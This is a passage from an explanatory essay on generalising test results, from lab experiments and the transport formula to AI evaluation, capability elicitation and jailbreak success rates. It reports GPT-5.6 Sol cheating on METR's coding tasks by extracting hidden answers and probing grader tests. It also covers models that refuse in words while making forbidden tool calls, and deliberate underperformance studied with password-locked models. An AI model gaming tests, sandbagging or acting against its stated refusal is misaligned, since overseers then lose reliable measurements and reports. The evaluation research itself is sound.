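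Jones, an economist, thinks Guala's position, especially in a later book, reduces experiments to a kind of model. According to Jones, Guala holds that laboratory work alone cannot establish external validity, because nobody can specify every background condition that might matter, so researchers also need data from the target. Jones replies that all empirical researchers select a few factors strong enough to matter and ignore the rest. Cosmologists, for example, apply particle accelerator results to the early universe, where nobody can make a matching field observation.

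Jones also asks how widely an analogy applies. If an experiment matches one market, economists need a further argument to apply the result to a second market that differs from both the experiment and the first market. The finding that arbitrage reduces preference reversals is also a generalisation from particular experiments, so someone would have to test where it holds, and those tests would raise the same question again, without end.

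Guala and Jones disagree less than they first seem to. In the 2003 article, Guala says that economists test the external validity of preference reversals by making the experiment more like real markets. He could also end Jones's regress by saying that researchers can stop once nobody can name another difference that would plausibly change the result. But then both men rely on background knowledge of which differences matter, and neither has a general method for acquiring it.

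### The extrapolator's circle

This need for background knowledge leads to a problem that the philosopher Daniel Steel called the "extrapolator's circle" in 2008. To know that a laboratory model is a good guide to the target, researchers must know that the two are alike in the relevant ways. But learning this seems to require studying the target, and if they could study it well enough, they would not need the model.

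*Against external validity* (Reiss, 2018) summarises Steel's solution, which is to compare mechanisms selectively. Researchers first work out, step by step, how a cause produces its effect in the model. Then they identify the steps at which the target is likely to differ. Because a difference at one step will affect later ones, they need only compare the model and the target at a point downstream of the suspected differences.

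Suppose a chemical causes tumours in rats in four steps. A liver enzyme turns it into a reactive compound, the compound attaches to DNA, the damaged DNA produces mutations, and cells with those mutations grow into a tumour. Toxicologists suspect that people and rats differ mainly in the enzyme. Instead of studying the enzyme in people in detail, they could measure how much of the compound is attached to DNA in people who have been exposed to the chemical. If the amount is similar to that in the rats, the suspected difference in the enzyme probably doesn't matter. This avoids the circle, because the toxicologists need to know only part of how the chemical acts in people, and they can learn it without waiting to see who develops cancer.

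The method works only if the list of likely differences is right. If people repair damaged DNA better than rats do, the measurement in this example would miss that difference, because repair happens after the compound has attached to the DNA. The toxicologists could measure mutations instead, since measurements later in the process generally catch more differences. But the last possible measurement is of tumours in people, and making it would mean studying people directly instead of extrapolating from rats.

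Reiss mainly objects that Steel's method requires too much knowledge. Biologists often accept that one thing causes another long before they understand how, and social scientists rarely know mechanisms well enough to compare them, as Steel admits.

### Starting from the target

Reiss objects more generally to first establishing a claim about a model and then asking whether it extends to the target. He thinks researchers take this detour because they regard randomised experiments as the best evidence and cannot run them on the target. But either step can fail. Let q be the probability that the claim about the model is true, and r the reliability of the step from model to target. The detour gives the target claim a probability of r × q. Suppose researchers could instead study the target directly by a weaker method that gives the claim a probability of p. The detour is better only if r × q is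 greater than p. With r = 0.85 and p = 0.7, q has to be above about 0.82.

This calculation somewhat undervalues studying the model to learn about the target. A claim about the target can be true even if the claim about the model is false, so r × q may be too low, and researchers can use both kinds of evidence instead of choosing one. But the calculation shows why more runs of the same test are of limited use, since they raise q and not r.

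Reiss recommends starting with a claim about the target and asking what evidence it needs. Some of that evidence is what one would expect to observe if the claim were true, such as a correlation between exposure to a chemical and cancer. The rest rules out other explanations. For example, some people thought that reported deaths from lung cancer might reflect mistaken diagnoses. A 1955 study showed that the error would then have to be about ten times as large among men as among women, and about ten times as large among older people as among younger ones. Nobody had a reason to expect doctors' errors to differ so much between these groups.

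Animal experiments have a more modest role in this approach. According to the International Agency for Research on Cancer, every known human carcinogen that scientists have adequately tested in animals has caused cancer in at least one species. If a chemical causes cancer in people, one should therefore expect it to do so in some animal, and a positive animal test gives the claim about people some support. But a chemical may cause cancer in mice and be harmless to people, so Reiss says that this support alone does not justify even weak confidence in the claim.

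Animal tests of vinyl chloride were useful because they showed researchers what to look for. Mice and rats exposed to the chemical developed angiosarcoma of the liver, and doctors later found the same disease in exposed people. Liver cancer has many causes, including alcohol and hepatitis, but angiosarcoma is so rare that those causes could hardly explain the cases among exposed people. Because the decisive evidence came from people, researchers did not have to show that rats were like humans.

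Someone taking this approach to the hypothetical coding agent might start with the claim that fewer than one in a thousand of a company's software changes will reach customers with a rewritten check. The main evidence would come from the company itself, for example from a small trial. The 400 laboratory runs would be a minor part of the case, useful mainly for showing the company's reviewers what to look for.

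Reiss assumes that researchers can usually study the target in some way, though perhaps not by experiment. This assumption holds for a chemical that factory workers have handled for years, but less well for something nobody has used yet. Before a drug or an AI model is released, the evidence about its actual use is limited to trials with a few users, so people have to rely more on models of the target. They then need rules like the one about carcinogens, and such rules come from long experience with many cases.

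### How often laboratory results hold

A much simpler policy is to assume that a laboratory result holds elsewhere unless somebody has a compelling reason to doubt it. Reiss calls this "simple induction" and agrees that it works for some claims, such as the claim that parachutes prevent serious injuries. But he thinks it leads to many bad inferences about toxic chemicals, because species differ greatly in what poisons them. Whether the policy is sensible in a given field depends on how often that field's laboratory results hold elsewhere, which psychologists have tried to measure.

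Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999), in *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, compared average laboratory and field effects on 38 topics, using 21 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of many others). They found a correlation of 0.73 between the two, and concluded that psychological laboratories had generally produced truths rather than trivialities.

Mitchell repeated the exercise with 217 comparisons from 82 meta-analyses. Some of these did not strictly compare the laboratory with the field, but less realistic conditions with more realistic ones, such as imaginary with real wrongs in research on forgiveness. He found a correlation of 0.71, or 0.64 if he included one extreme case. The following figures, which leave out the extreme case, show that agreement varied widely between fields and between strong and weak effects. Effect sizes are correlations, so 0 means no effect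 and 1 the strongest possible.

| Laboratory effects | Comparisons | Correlation with field effects | Share that changed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 216 | 0.71 | 14% |
| Industrial and organisational psychology | 72 | 0.89 | 3% |
| Social psychology | 80 | 0.53 | 26% |
| Small (up to 0.20) | 112 | 0.47 | 23% |
| Medium (0.20 to 0.40) | 66 | 0.56 | 6% |
| Large (above 0.40) | 38 | 0.83 | 3% |

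In 30 of the 215 cases that Mitchell could count, the effect changed direction between the laboratory and the field. For example, a treatment might make people more helpful in the laboratory but less helpful in the field. Some of the changes are probably due to chance, since an effect close to zero can easily come out slightly positive in one set of studies and slightly negative in another. Social psychologists study many small effects, which partly explains why their results held up less well.

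Laboratory and field effects can also differ widely in individual cases even when the two are highly correlated. Both averaged 0.17, and the average difference was 0.01, but the standard deviation of the differences was 0.18, about as large as the average effect. If the differences followed a bell curve, a laboratory effect of average size would vanish, reverse, or more than roughly double in the field in about a third of cases.

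The correlation between laboratory and field results for a whole discipline is an uncertain guide to particular topics within it. In industrial and organisational psychology, the correlation was 0.97 for organisational behaviour but 0.74 for the evaluation of employees' performance. Leadership studies reversed the general pattern, with a higher correlation in social psychology (0.93) than in organisational psychology (0.63), though these figures rest on only 7 and 10 comparisons.

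A later review by Coppock and Green (2014), *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, found similar agreement between parallel laboratory and field experiments, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Coppock and Green warn that the ad hoc way in which researchers construct such comparisons may distort this figure. Researchers may also be more likely to test an effect in the field if they already expect to find it there, which would make laboratory results look more reliable than they are.

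Mitchell noticed that psychologists often cited the 1999 study to reassure readers about new laboratory findings. They were assuming that its conclusion, drawn from 38 comparisons, would hold for effects it had not covered. He also thought that the amount of agreement needed depends on the decision. Even a low correlation may justify another experiment, but a high one may not be enough for a government considering an expensive programme, because it has to know whether this particular effect will keep its direction and most of its size.

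## Recalculating a test result for a different mix of situations

Mitchell's correlations show how often laboratory results have held across a whole field. Someone who knows how a particular test differs from a particular use can sometimes do better by calculating what the result would be in the new setting. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when this is possible, a problem they call transportability.

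Pearl and Bareinboim complain that earlier writers, including Campbell and Stanley, mostly listed "threats", meaning ways a generalisation might fail, and rarely stated what would have to be true for it to succeed. They argue that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private" because listing threats looks prudent and stating assumptions invites criticism.

### The transport formula

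In their simplest example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and measure a treatment's effect separately in each age group. They want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment affects seventy-year-olds in the same way in both cities, and likewise for every other age, the researchers can keep the Los Angeles result for each age group and average these results using New York's ages:

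effect in the target = sum over types z of (effect measured within z) × (share of z in the target)

Pearl and Bareinboim write this as P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z), summed over z. Here y is the outcome, z is the age group, and the asterisk marks New York. The term do(x) means the experimenters assigned treatment x instead of letting people choose it.

For an AI test, z can be the type of conversation and y a failure, so the sum is the failure rate in deployment. The calculation assumes that the system behaves the same way within each type in the test and in deployment, and that the test included every type that occurs in deployment.

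Demographers have used this kind of weighting for about a century. Pearl and Bareinboim add the question of why we should expect the effect within an age group to be the same in two places.

### Three types of conversation

Suppose a developer sorts chatbot conversations into ordinary, emotional and adversarial ones, and measures how often the chatbot gives a dangerous reply in each group. Most of the conversations are adversarial because the testers are looking for failures. The numbers in this example are invented.

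| Type | Failure rate | Share of test | Share of deployment | Failures per million deployed conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01% | 10% | 95% | 95 |
| Emotional | 0.5% | 20% | 4.9% | 245 |
| Adversarial | 20% | 70% | 0.1% | 200 |
| All | | 100% | 100% | 540 |

The chatbot fails in 14.1% of the test conversations (0.1 × 0.01% + 0.2 × 0.5% + 0.7 × 20%). The same calculation with the deployment shares gives 0.054%, about 260 times lower. The results differ only because the mix of conversations does, since the chatbot's failure rate for each type of conversation is the same in both calculations.

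The lower figure depends heavily on shares that are hard to measure. Adversarial conversations make up one in a thousand conversations but cause more than a third of the failures. If their true share were five in a thousand, the overall failure rate would be about 0.13%.

The recalculated rate is also sensitive to how many conversations of each type the developer tested, so a mix that is good for finding failures can give a poor estimate of how common they are. In a test of 10,000 conversations with this mix, only 1,000 are ordinary. If ordinary conversations fail 0.01% of the time, the testers would probably see no failures among them, but that result would show only that the failure rate for ordinary conversations is probably below 0.3%. Since ordinary conversations make up 95% of use, the overall rate could then be about 0.33%, six times the estimate.

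Suppose that 2% of deployed conversations involve a new tool that nobody tested, while the other 98% keep the proportions in the table. The formula needs a failure rate for the new tool, and nobody has measured one. If the chatbot never fails with the tool, the overall rate is about 0.05%, and if it always fails, the rate is about 2.05%. More tests of the three familiar types would not narrow this range. But if the developer tried 300 typical conversations with the tool and saw no failures, the chatbot's failure rate with the tool would probably be below 1%, and the upper limit on the overall rate would fall to about 0.07%.

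### Choosing what to sort by

The formula can go wrong if researchers group people by a stand-in for the trait that changes the treatment's effect. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine that nobody recorded age in either city, but that researchers know how well people speak the language, which is related to age. If New Yorkers speak it better only because they learn it younger, the two cities have the same mix of ages, and the Los Angeles result applies without reweighting. But if New Yorkers speak it better because they are older, the treatment may affect them differently, and using the Los Angeles result unchanged would be a mistake. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases using the language data alone, so Pearl and Bareinboim call transportability a causal notion, not a statistical one.

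A developer would face the same problem when sorting conversations by length. Suppose that 90% of the long conversations in a test are adversarial, because red-teamers keep trying, while 99% of those in deployment come from ordinary people working on long documents. With the rates above, the chatbot fails in about 18% of long conversations in the test but in only 0.2% of those in deployment. Weighting by length would apply the 18% rate to long conversations in deployment and so overestimate how often the chatbot fails there.

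Pearl and Bareinboim give a procedure for deciding what to measure. Researchers draw a diagram of what influences what and mark every place where the two settings might differ. They then use a set of rules to determine whether the available data are enough to calculate the effect in the target setting, and which formula to use. If they mark the whole diagram, they can't carry any result over, so they must already know roughly where the settings differ, which is hard to learn because of Steel's circle.

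Text makes the choice harder because, as *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out, any statistical method has to turn text into numbers first, and this loses some of what the text contained. The paper derives limits on how well a model will perform in the new setting, given how much the lost information could matter.

### What changes when a model goes into use

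A customer can change how a model responds to the same user requests by rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions that a deployed model receives before the user's first message). According to *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), these instructions set the assistant's identity, its tools and when it should refuse, and vendors revise them from one release to the next.

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt. They measured separately how well each model distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones and how readily it refused. The prompts mostly changed how readily the models refused. All 13 refused more readily when the prompt told them to prioritise refusing unsafe requests than when it told them to prioritise answering.

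For a model with roughly average ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones, the average thresholds Gupta and Tanwisuth report imply that moving from the "answer" prompts to the "refuse" prompts would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 73% to 81%, and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. The failure rate for a type of request can therefore change with the system prompt. The evidence is weaker for the newest models, because they tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each.

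Giving a model tools can matter more. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models on harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had a plain chat version and a version with tools available, such as one that changes a student's grade. When a model refused the chat version, it still made a forbidden tool call in the tool version between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) of the time. Part of the difference between chat and tool use may come from wording, because only the tool versions named specific tools.

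The system prompt also affected this gap. For Gemma 3 27B, the share was 25% with a neutral prompt and 3% with one that stressed safety. Such prompts do not solve the problem, however. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found 219 cases across six models in which a model with a system prompt that stressed safety refused in words while carrying out the forbidden action.

A developer could respond by including the system prompt and tools in the definition of each type. "Emotional conversation" would become "emotional conversation, under this customer's prompt, with access to email". This makes it more plausible that the model behaves the same way within each type, but it creates many more types to test. Three types of conversation, eight system prompts and five sets of tools make 120 combinations, and each untested combination leaves a gap like the one left by the new tool.

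The problem returns with each new model version, because failure rates can change for every type of situation at once. Users change too, partly in response to the model. Pearl and Bareinboim describe a similar case in medicine: once a trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease, companies sell products that lower it, and the population no longer matches the one in the trial. When the treatment affects how common each type is, each type should be weighted by the share it would have under the treatment. For a chatbot, these are the shares once the new model is in use, which last year's conversations may not show. If a warmer model raised emotional conversations from 4.9% to 15% of use, and ordinary ones fell by the same amount, the failure rate in the example would nearly double, to 0.10%.

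When attackers pass a successful trick to one another, the failure rate within the adversarial type rises. Correcting the share of each type of situation would not account for that increase.

There is some evidence that changes in requests matter in practice. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared users' requests with the examples used in instruction tuning (training on sample requests and replies). Larger differences were associated with worse performance after deployment.

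### Correcting a sample statistically

Statisticians have adapted the formula to AI evaluations in which human ratings are scarce and come from unrepresentative people or conversations. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026), for example, defines "deployment-weighted scores", which average a model's results for each type of situation, weighted by how common that type is in deployment rather than in the test.

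*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating the average rating that a target group of people would give a system's replies. The method combines two approaches. The first trains a model on the available human ratings to predict the target group's ratings. It also uses "persona" ratings, which a language model produces by playing a rater of a certain age, sex or background. The second reweights the human ratings so that the raters and conversations resemble the target, and also corrects for raters who drop out.

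The combined estimate starts with the average prediction for the target group. It then adds the average difference between the real human ratings and their predictions, after reweighting those ratings to resemble the target group. If the average prediction is 3.2 out of 4 and the reweighted human ratings are on average 0.3 lower than predicted, the estimate is 2.9. Poor weights do little damage if the predictions are right, because the errors then average zero, and the correction removes the predictions' error if the weights are right. Statisticians therefore call the estimate doubly robust. The formal guarantee requires the product of the errors in the predictions and the weights to shrink fast enough as the sample grows, so a good component can make up for a weaker one.

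Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on an artificial dataset and on two others, PRISM and DICES, that mix real conversations with simulated elements. GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings in PRISM, while the ratings in DICES came from real people. The table shows how often each method's 95% confidence interval contained the true average, which should happen 95% of the time.

| Method | Artificial | PRISM | DICES |
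|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of human ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Reweighting alone | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Prediction alone | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| Doubly robust | 100% | 93% | 86% |

This is a large improvement, though 86% is still short of 95%. How the weights are estimated also matters, since a more traditional doubly robust version reached only 32% on DICES.

The method relies on the same assumptions as the transport formula. Guerdan and colleagues assume that the same kind of rater would rate the same content in the same way in both settings, and that the original sample covers everything in the target. They also assume that, among similar raters and content, dropping out is unrelated to the rating. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) makes similar assumptions to estimate a predictive model's risk before deployment when some outcomes are missing. The experiments by Guerdan and colleagues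 estimate average ratings, which is much easier than estimating a failure rate of one in ten thousand.

Reweighting is especially difficult when someone uses human ratings of an old model's replies to judge a new model. The usual weight for a reply is the new model's probability of writing it divided by the old model's. If the new model is 10% less likely to choose each token of a 200-token reply, the weight is 0.9 to the power of 200, or less than a billionth. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) explains that with weights this small, the correction nearly disappears. Its method instead gives more weight to old replies whose meaning is close to that of the new model's replies. This method beat the alternatives in the paper's tests, but it works only if the measure of meaning captures whatever makes a reply good or bad.

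To correct for the errors of an automated judge, an AI model that grades replies, evaluators must choose what to treat as constant. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a correction can fail if it assumes that a given verdict is equally trustworthy everywhere. Suppose a judge flags 90% of bad replies and 5% of good ones. If half the replies are bad, about 95% of its flags are correct. If 1% are bad, only about 15% of the same judge's flags are correct.

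Reweighting cannot correct for a change in behaviour when the mix of situations stays the same. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied classifiers that answer only when they are confident enough. When requests outside the classifier's scope rose to 30%, the share of its answers that were correct fell to 75%. Exact reweighting raised this share to 94%, but the classifier then answered only 46% of requests. When the correct answers changed but the requests did not, the weights contained "no corrective signal", and only fresh labels helped.

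Developers can check for such changes instead of assuming there are none. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) adjust a cheap automated judge to match a small set of trusted ratings. For each new version of a system, they collect a few more trusted ratings and test whether the adjusted judge is still right on average. In an experiment with 4,961 prompts, this test showed that the adjustment still worked for three altered versions but failed for one designed to be unhelpful. GPT-5 supplied the trusted ratings, so the experiment does not show how well the judge would match people's ratings.

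This check works best for averages of common outcomes. In the invented example, where the failure rate is 0.054%, a developer would have to check about 18,500 deployed conversations to expect ten failures.

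## What capability elicitation shows

A single success can show that a model is able to do something, even if testers don't know how common each type of conversation is. But models often succeed only after testers have worked on them, so the result depends on how much work the testers did.

### From the first score to the best one

Suppose testers want to know how well a model can break into computers. They choose tasks with a clear sign of success, such as the capture-the-flag exercises described earlier, and set some aside for the final measurement. They develop their methods on the rest, to avoid fitting them to the exercises whose results they will report.

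Evaluators first change the prompt, for example by telling the model to plan its work and check its answer. Next they add tools, such as a command line, and a scaffold that helps the model keep track of a long task. The AI Security Institute also lists setups in which several copies of a model criticise one another's work.

Then the testers raise the limit on tokens and let the model try each exercise several times. If a model solves an exercise in 5% of independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 40% in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 92% in fifty. The testers may also fine-tune the model on good solutions. Finally, they run the best version on the exercises they set aside and report the result.

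Testers have to decide which failures to repair during elicitation. Guidelines from METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, distinguish "spurious" failures from "real" ones. A spurious failure has a simple fix that would work on almost any task, as when the scaffold cuts off the instructions or the model waits for a confirmation that nobody will send. Under METR's guidelines, testers should repair these failures even during the final measurement. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. Testers should try to prevent real failures during practice but count any that remain. Other failures have fixes that help on some tasks and hurt on others. For example, an agent that checks every step makes fewer mistakes but may run out of tokens. METR lets testers either repair such failures in the final measurement or address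 the main ones in practice and count the rest.

METR described its guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. The guidelines also let testers count a run with a spurious failure as a success instead of repeating it. Part of the score is then the testers' opinion of what the model would have done without the failure.

Picking the best version can also reward luck. Suppose ten scaffolds are equally good, and each gives the model an even chance of solving each of fifty exercises. The scaffolds would average twenty-five solved exercises, but the best of the ten will probably solve about thirty. Running the winner on fresh exercises removes this advantage.

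### What successes and failures prove

A successful elicitation attempt proves that the model can produce the result with the method used. To prove after a failed attempt that the model lacks the capability, testers would have to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has invented yet. Repeating the same method cannot do this, because a different scaffold might let the model succeed every time.

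AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated network for practising attacks on operational technology (the systems that control physical equipment). The model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network and could not complete the attack, so its failure was little evidence of how well it would attack the industrial part. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed both of AISI's simulated networks. Because the model had changed, this doesn't show that the earlier version could have done so with better elicitation.

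Testers also have to check how the model succeeded, because it may have memorised the solution, guessed luckily or exploited a fault in the scoring. METR's guidelines suggest looking for long verbatim quotations from existing solutions to detect memorisation. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five runs, to rule out lucky successes.

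A prompt can supply a missing skill, just as fine-tuning can. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model "possesses" a capability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform well on the task. A prompt that tells the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French-English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies much of the knowledge the task requires. The distinction matters less to someone worried about misuse, since a criminal could also include a dictionary in the prompt.

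A model may also do badly on purpose, which makes a low score still weaker evidence that it lacks a capability.

### Recovering hidden capabilities

Testers usually can't tell how much performance they have missed, because they don't know the model's best possible performance. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding a known level of performance. They trained models to do well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. The main tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice questions.

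When a task required long answers, fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Training on one subject often unlocked others too, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password.

Fine-tuning worked less well with poor examples. When the researchers used solutions from Llama 7B, a small model that made many mistakes, the locked models often stayed far below their hidden level of ability, however many solutions they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues think this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used examples from an earlier Claude model to elicit dangerous capabilities.

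The researchers also tried rewarding correct answers instead of supplying examples. This recovered most of the hidden programming ability, but it worked poorly in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one. The model found too few correct solutions for the rewards to have much effect.

These experiments may make elicitation look easier than it is. The researchers had trained the models specifically to perform the hidden skills well, which may have made those skills easier to recover. In a small experiment with models locked from the start of training, recovery took two to four times as many examples. People also couldn't write the examples needed to elicit a skill that no person has, if a model had one.

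### What more computation reveals

Current models have no password that reveals their best possible performance, so researchers in later experiments increase the computation and see whether scores keep rising. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). In every test they used the same simple scaffold, which summarised earlier work when it grew too long for the model to read at once.

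Each model ran every task ten times and could keep submitting answers within a run. In half of the runs, the feedback after each answer showed whether it was correct or, on the medical benchmark, gave a partial score. In the other half, the feedback confirmed only that the answer had been saved.

The table gives the average gain from raising the token limit from its usual level to the study's. The last two columns compare using the full token budget on one run with dividing it among ten shorter runs and counting a success if any of them succeeded.

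| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Gain (points) | Success in one run | Success in any of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
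| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

On HealthBench, raising only the token limit would suggest that extra computation doesn't help, but ten separate runs raised the success rate by 28 points. This gain is hard to use in practice because a patient with ten different answers doesn't know which is right. When McFadyen and colleagues graded only the first or last answer in a run, scores fell on most benchmarks, and they fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

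The gains in programming are small partly because testers already use high token limits. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The measured gap between an initial result and one with a higher limit therefore depends on how many tokens the first test allowed.

The FrontierMath result comes from only twelve problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means solving about one and a half more. Gains on that benchmark and on Humanity's Last Exam also varied widely between models. McFadyen and colleagues consider their results a lower bound, since they did not try more elaborate scaffolds or search methods.

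Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated attempts raised scores by 25 points when models were told whether each answer was correct, but by only 9 points when they were not. A programmer can often provide such feedback by running the code, but someone with an open research question has no known answer to check against.

In cybersecurity, AISI measures a model's 80% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours. The newest models tested, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, completed nearly all of the longest tasks even with 2.5 million tokens, so the tasks also limited what AISI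 could measure.

A low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because they need the most tokens. No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also benefited more from large budgets. Over the past year of releases, the trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so estimates of how fast AI is improving depend on the budget.

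### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden strategy to raise its score. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade its work.

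The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

All three estimates come from the same runs, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. According to Transformer, by the lowest estimate Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

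Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate the model, because it might have solved the task honestly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting the attempt as a success measures how well the model can satisfy the scoring software by any means. That is evidence of skill at finding exploits, but a customer who wanted working software would not get it. Excluding these attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, and the suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more to begin with (METR, 2026).

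METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement of what Sol can do. It also thinks the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. Testers could forbid the tricks more clearly, or close the loopholes and rerun the tasks, but this would change the test conditions and might produce a fourth estimate.

METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks, and that it would not make fully automated AI research possible. METR based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so the conclusion doesn't depend on choosing one of the three time horizons. The evaluation agreement required OpenAI to approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

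### Who else could apply the treatment

An elicited success is relevant to deployment if users, or the system itself, could use a similar elicitation method. Anyone can copy a prompt, but people can fine-tune a model only if they have its weights (the numbers that define it) or a service that lets them modify it. Extra attempts are of little use to a novice who can't tell a good answer from a bad one. An uplift study can test whether the model helps such a novice more than an ordinary search engine would.

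An agent might improve its performance by writing new tools, starting copies of itself or spending more tokens. Whether it can do so in deployment depends partly on its permissions and budget. If a company prevents an agent from starting copies, a score that depended on many copies working together is weak evidence of what the agent can do in that deployment.

Cost also matters, but it is often a small obstacle. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI and the security company Irregular ran in parallel, allowing models up to 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 per attempt, a 5% success rate means $200 per success, and a 0.1% rate means $10,000. A criminal group could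 afford either, but on a real network someone might notice before the group had made a thousand attempts.

As tokens become cheaper, elicitation that only a government could afford may come within reach of ordinary users. Elicitation methods also improve. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU Code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. This requirement is reasonable, but users will have methods that did not exist when the developer ran its tests.

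METR's 2024 guidelines address this by having testers declare that any safety margin is large enough to cover later improvements. Ideally, another team then tries to beat the score, and the testers later compare their projection with what the model achieves. The margin may need to be large. In AISI's cyber tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. A developer can repeat its tests and withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

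### Must the test resemble use?

Elicitation is an intervention experiment in Knorr Cetina's sense, so the test doesn't have to resemble real use if the testers claim only the effect they produced. If an agent with an unusual scaffold finds a working attack on a widely used program, the attack exists even if no customer uses that scaffold. But if the agent solves a puzzle and the testers conclude that it could break into a company, the puzzle has to resemble the company's network in the ways that matter, which may include having alarms and staff who respond to them.

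The objection is weaker when the claim is that a model cannot do something, a claim developers often need to make before release. Such a claim assumes that nobody outside will find a better way to elicit the capability than the testers did. For this to be plausible, the test must be at least as favourable to the model as anything users could arrange, with equally good tools and as much expertise and computation, but it need not resemble ordinary use. A failure under those conditions is good evidence that the model lacks the capability, especially if scores have stopped rising. But in the study by McFadyen and colleagues, all ten models tested on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens.

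## From successful attacks to rates of harm

Extra attempts also raise the attack success rate, the number that red teams report most often. Most of this research concerns jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to comply with requests it is supposed to refuse. Researchers usually calculate the rate as the share of goals met rather than the share of attempts that succeed, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out. A goal is a forbidden request, such as one for help with a phishing website, and it counts as met whether the team gets an answer on its first try or its four-hundredth.

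### What the rate counts

The chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance per try, as with repeated attempts at a capture-the-flag exercise. If p stays at 0.1% for every try, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 tries and 63% after 1,000.

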